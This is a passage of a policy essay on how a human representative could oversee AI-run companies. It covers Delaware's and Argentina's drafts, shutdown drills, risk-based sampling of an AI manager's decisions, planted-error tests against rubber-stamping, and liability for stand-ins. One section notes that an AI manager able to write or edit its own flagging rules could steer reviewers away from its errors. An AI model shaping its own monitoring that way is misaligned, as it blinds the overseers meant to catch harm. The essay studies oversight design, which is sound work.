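The public would not know who the representative is. The name goes to the registered agent, and the public certificate may not include it. The sandbox application has to name a human point of contact and disclose that person's criminal convictions, but the contact need not be the representative. If the representative resigns, the registered agent must be told within five days, but no provision sets a deadline for naming a replacement. The draft also lets an "agent" sign filings for the owner without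 specifying that the agent be human, so software might even provide the signature under the perjury warning.

Argentina's bill on non-human corporations required more human involvement when a company was formed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that even its most autonomous format needed a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter's liability is a weak safeguard because it is tied to formation, and harm such as a battery fire is likelier to occur three years later.

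"Real control" is too vague a phrase for a statute, but an inspector can check its parts.

| Part of real control | How an inspector could check it | What Delaware's draft gives the representative |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the agent | The human halts it in an unannounced drill, without asking anyone's permission | None; the owner swears that it can terminate the agent |
| Access to records | The human opens the record of any decision the inspector picks | No separate right; access belongs to the owner |
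| Time and skill | Working hours, number of companies served, share of planted errors caught | No requirement |
| Personal exposure | Assets or insurance, and a penalty for neglecting each listed task | Consent to lawsuits, but no duty to neglect |

The simplest amendment would require the representative to pass all four checks before the AIC starts trading. A founder who runs a small company could serve as the representative.

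### How much one person can review

Suppose the battery company's AI manager makes 10,000 decisions a day, most of them price changes and replies to customers. A reviewer who spends just under five minutes on each decision can examine 100 in a working day, or 1% of them. Suppose also that ten of the 10,000 are serious errors, such as accepting cells that overheat, and that the reviewer recognises every error they examine.

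If the reviewer picks at random, each error has a 1% chance of being in the sample. The chance of seeing at least one that day is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

so on nine days out of ten the reviewer sees nothing wrong and could honestly report that all is well.

Sampling by risk changes this. Suppose simple rules flag 500 decisions a day for closer attention, including all those about new suppliers, changes to the safety tests and customer reports of smoke. Suppose also that these 500 contain eight of the ten errors.

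| How the reviewer picks 100 decisions | Errors seen per day, on average | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| From the 500 flagged decisions | 1.6 | 83% |
| 80 flagged, 20 at random from the rest | 1.3 | 76% |
| From 500 flagged decisions that contain none of the errors | 0 | 0% |

With the same hours, the reviewer sees 16 times as many errors. But the last row shows what happens if the flags are wrong, which could easily happen if the AI manager decides what to flag. Someone else should therefore write the flagging rules, and the manager should not be able to edit them. Using 20 of the 100 reviews on randomly chosen unflagged decisions catches slightly fewer errors each day but protects against this failure. If the flags missed all ten errors, the random reviews would find one only about every ten weeks, but without them the reviewer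 would never learn that the flags were failing.

The human should have to approve in advance the few decisions that could burn down a house or empty the company's accounts, because a review afterwards would come too late to stop a battery from leaving the warehouse. Ten approvals a day would take less than an hour at the same pace.

Small firms would struggle to pay for this. One full-time reviewer on $60,000 a year would use up everything the battery company earns, and checking all 10,000 decisions would take 100 reviewers. Such a business can afford little more than a part-time overseer who checks only flagged decisions and a few random ones.

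### Scapegoats, delay and rubber stamps

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The human who answers for an AI-run company could likewise be punished for a decision nobody could have foreseen.

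The senior managers regime suggests how to avoid this. The statute should list the human's duties, such as keeping the shutdown working, reviewing flagged decisions and reporting accidents, and should punish the human only for failing to do them. If the overseer did all this and the house burned down anyway, the company, its insurer or its owner should compensate the family. An overseer's salary and savings will rarely cover a $1 million fire, so the CLS Blue Sky Blog article on A-corps is right to warn against a system that holds only the humans behind AI agents accountable.

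A human in the loop also slows the company down, and speed is part of what its owner wants from it. Arbel and colleagues design the A-corp to operate "without continuous human oversight". But reviewing decisions afterward barely slows the company, and prior approval delays only a handful of decisions. The objection is stronger in businesses such as share trading, where a harmful decision can take effect within a fraction of a second. There the human can set limits in advance and stop the agent when it reaches them, but cannot approve individual trades.

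The objection with the most evidence behind it is that the human will rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, as the nominee directors show. Even a conscientious reviewer who approves 99 sound decisions in a row will read the hundredth less carefully. The job is also getting harder, because the most capable AI systems are becoming more difficult to oversee, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A reviewer should therefore compare the AI manager's records with evidence the AI did not write, such as bank statements and suppliers' delivery notes.

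Regulators can measure rubber-stamping directly. Airports test luggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. An inspector could likewise plant ten bad decisions among those awaiting approval. An overseer who normally catches half of such errors would miss all ten about once in 1,000 tests, so approving all ten would strongly suggest rubber-stamping.

The same tests help with the question that Hoel and Aguirre leave open. A stand-in hired only as a name can show a passport, but will struggle to halt the software on demand or explain why yesterday's cells came from a new supplier. The penalty for failing should fall mainly on the owner, who chose the stand-in and saves money by it. Suppose a genuine part-time overseer costs the battery company $15,000 a year and a stand-in costs $5,000. If an owner found to have hired a stand-in loses limited liability for accidents,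 the owner owes the $800,000 that the company could not pay after a fire, an expected cost of $16,000 a year. Since the stand-in saves $10,000 a year, hiring one stops paying once the chance of exposure passes 62.5%. Ordinary lawsuits would seldom make exposure that likely, but regular unannounced drills might.

If the owner is a company with no assets, the people who control it must bear this liability too. Limiting how many AI-run companies one person may oversee would remove the cheapest stand-ins, who can charge little because their risk is small and they collect fees from hundreds of companies. The limit should depend on how many hours of review each company needs. If each needs two hours a day, a person working eight hours can properly oversee at most four.

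The law also has to cover what happens when the human dies, resigns or fails a drill. Britain's period of one to three months to fill the post is too long when the company is run by software that never stops working. A better rule would bar the AI manager from taking new orders until a new human has passed the same checks, but let it keep paying wages, answering customers and recalling faulty batteries.
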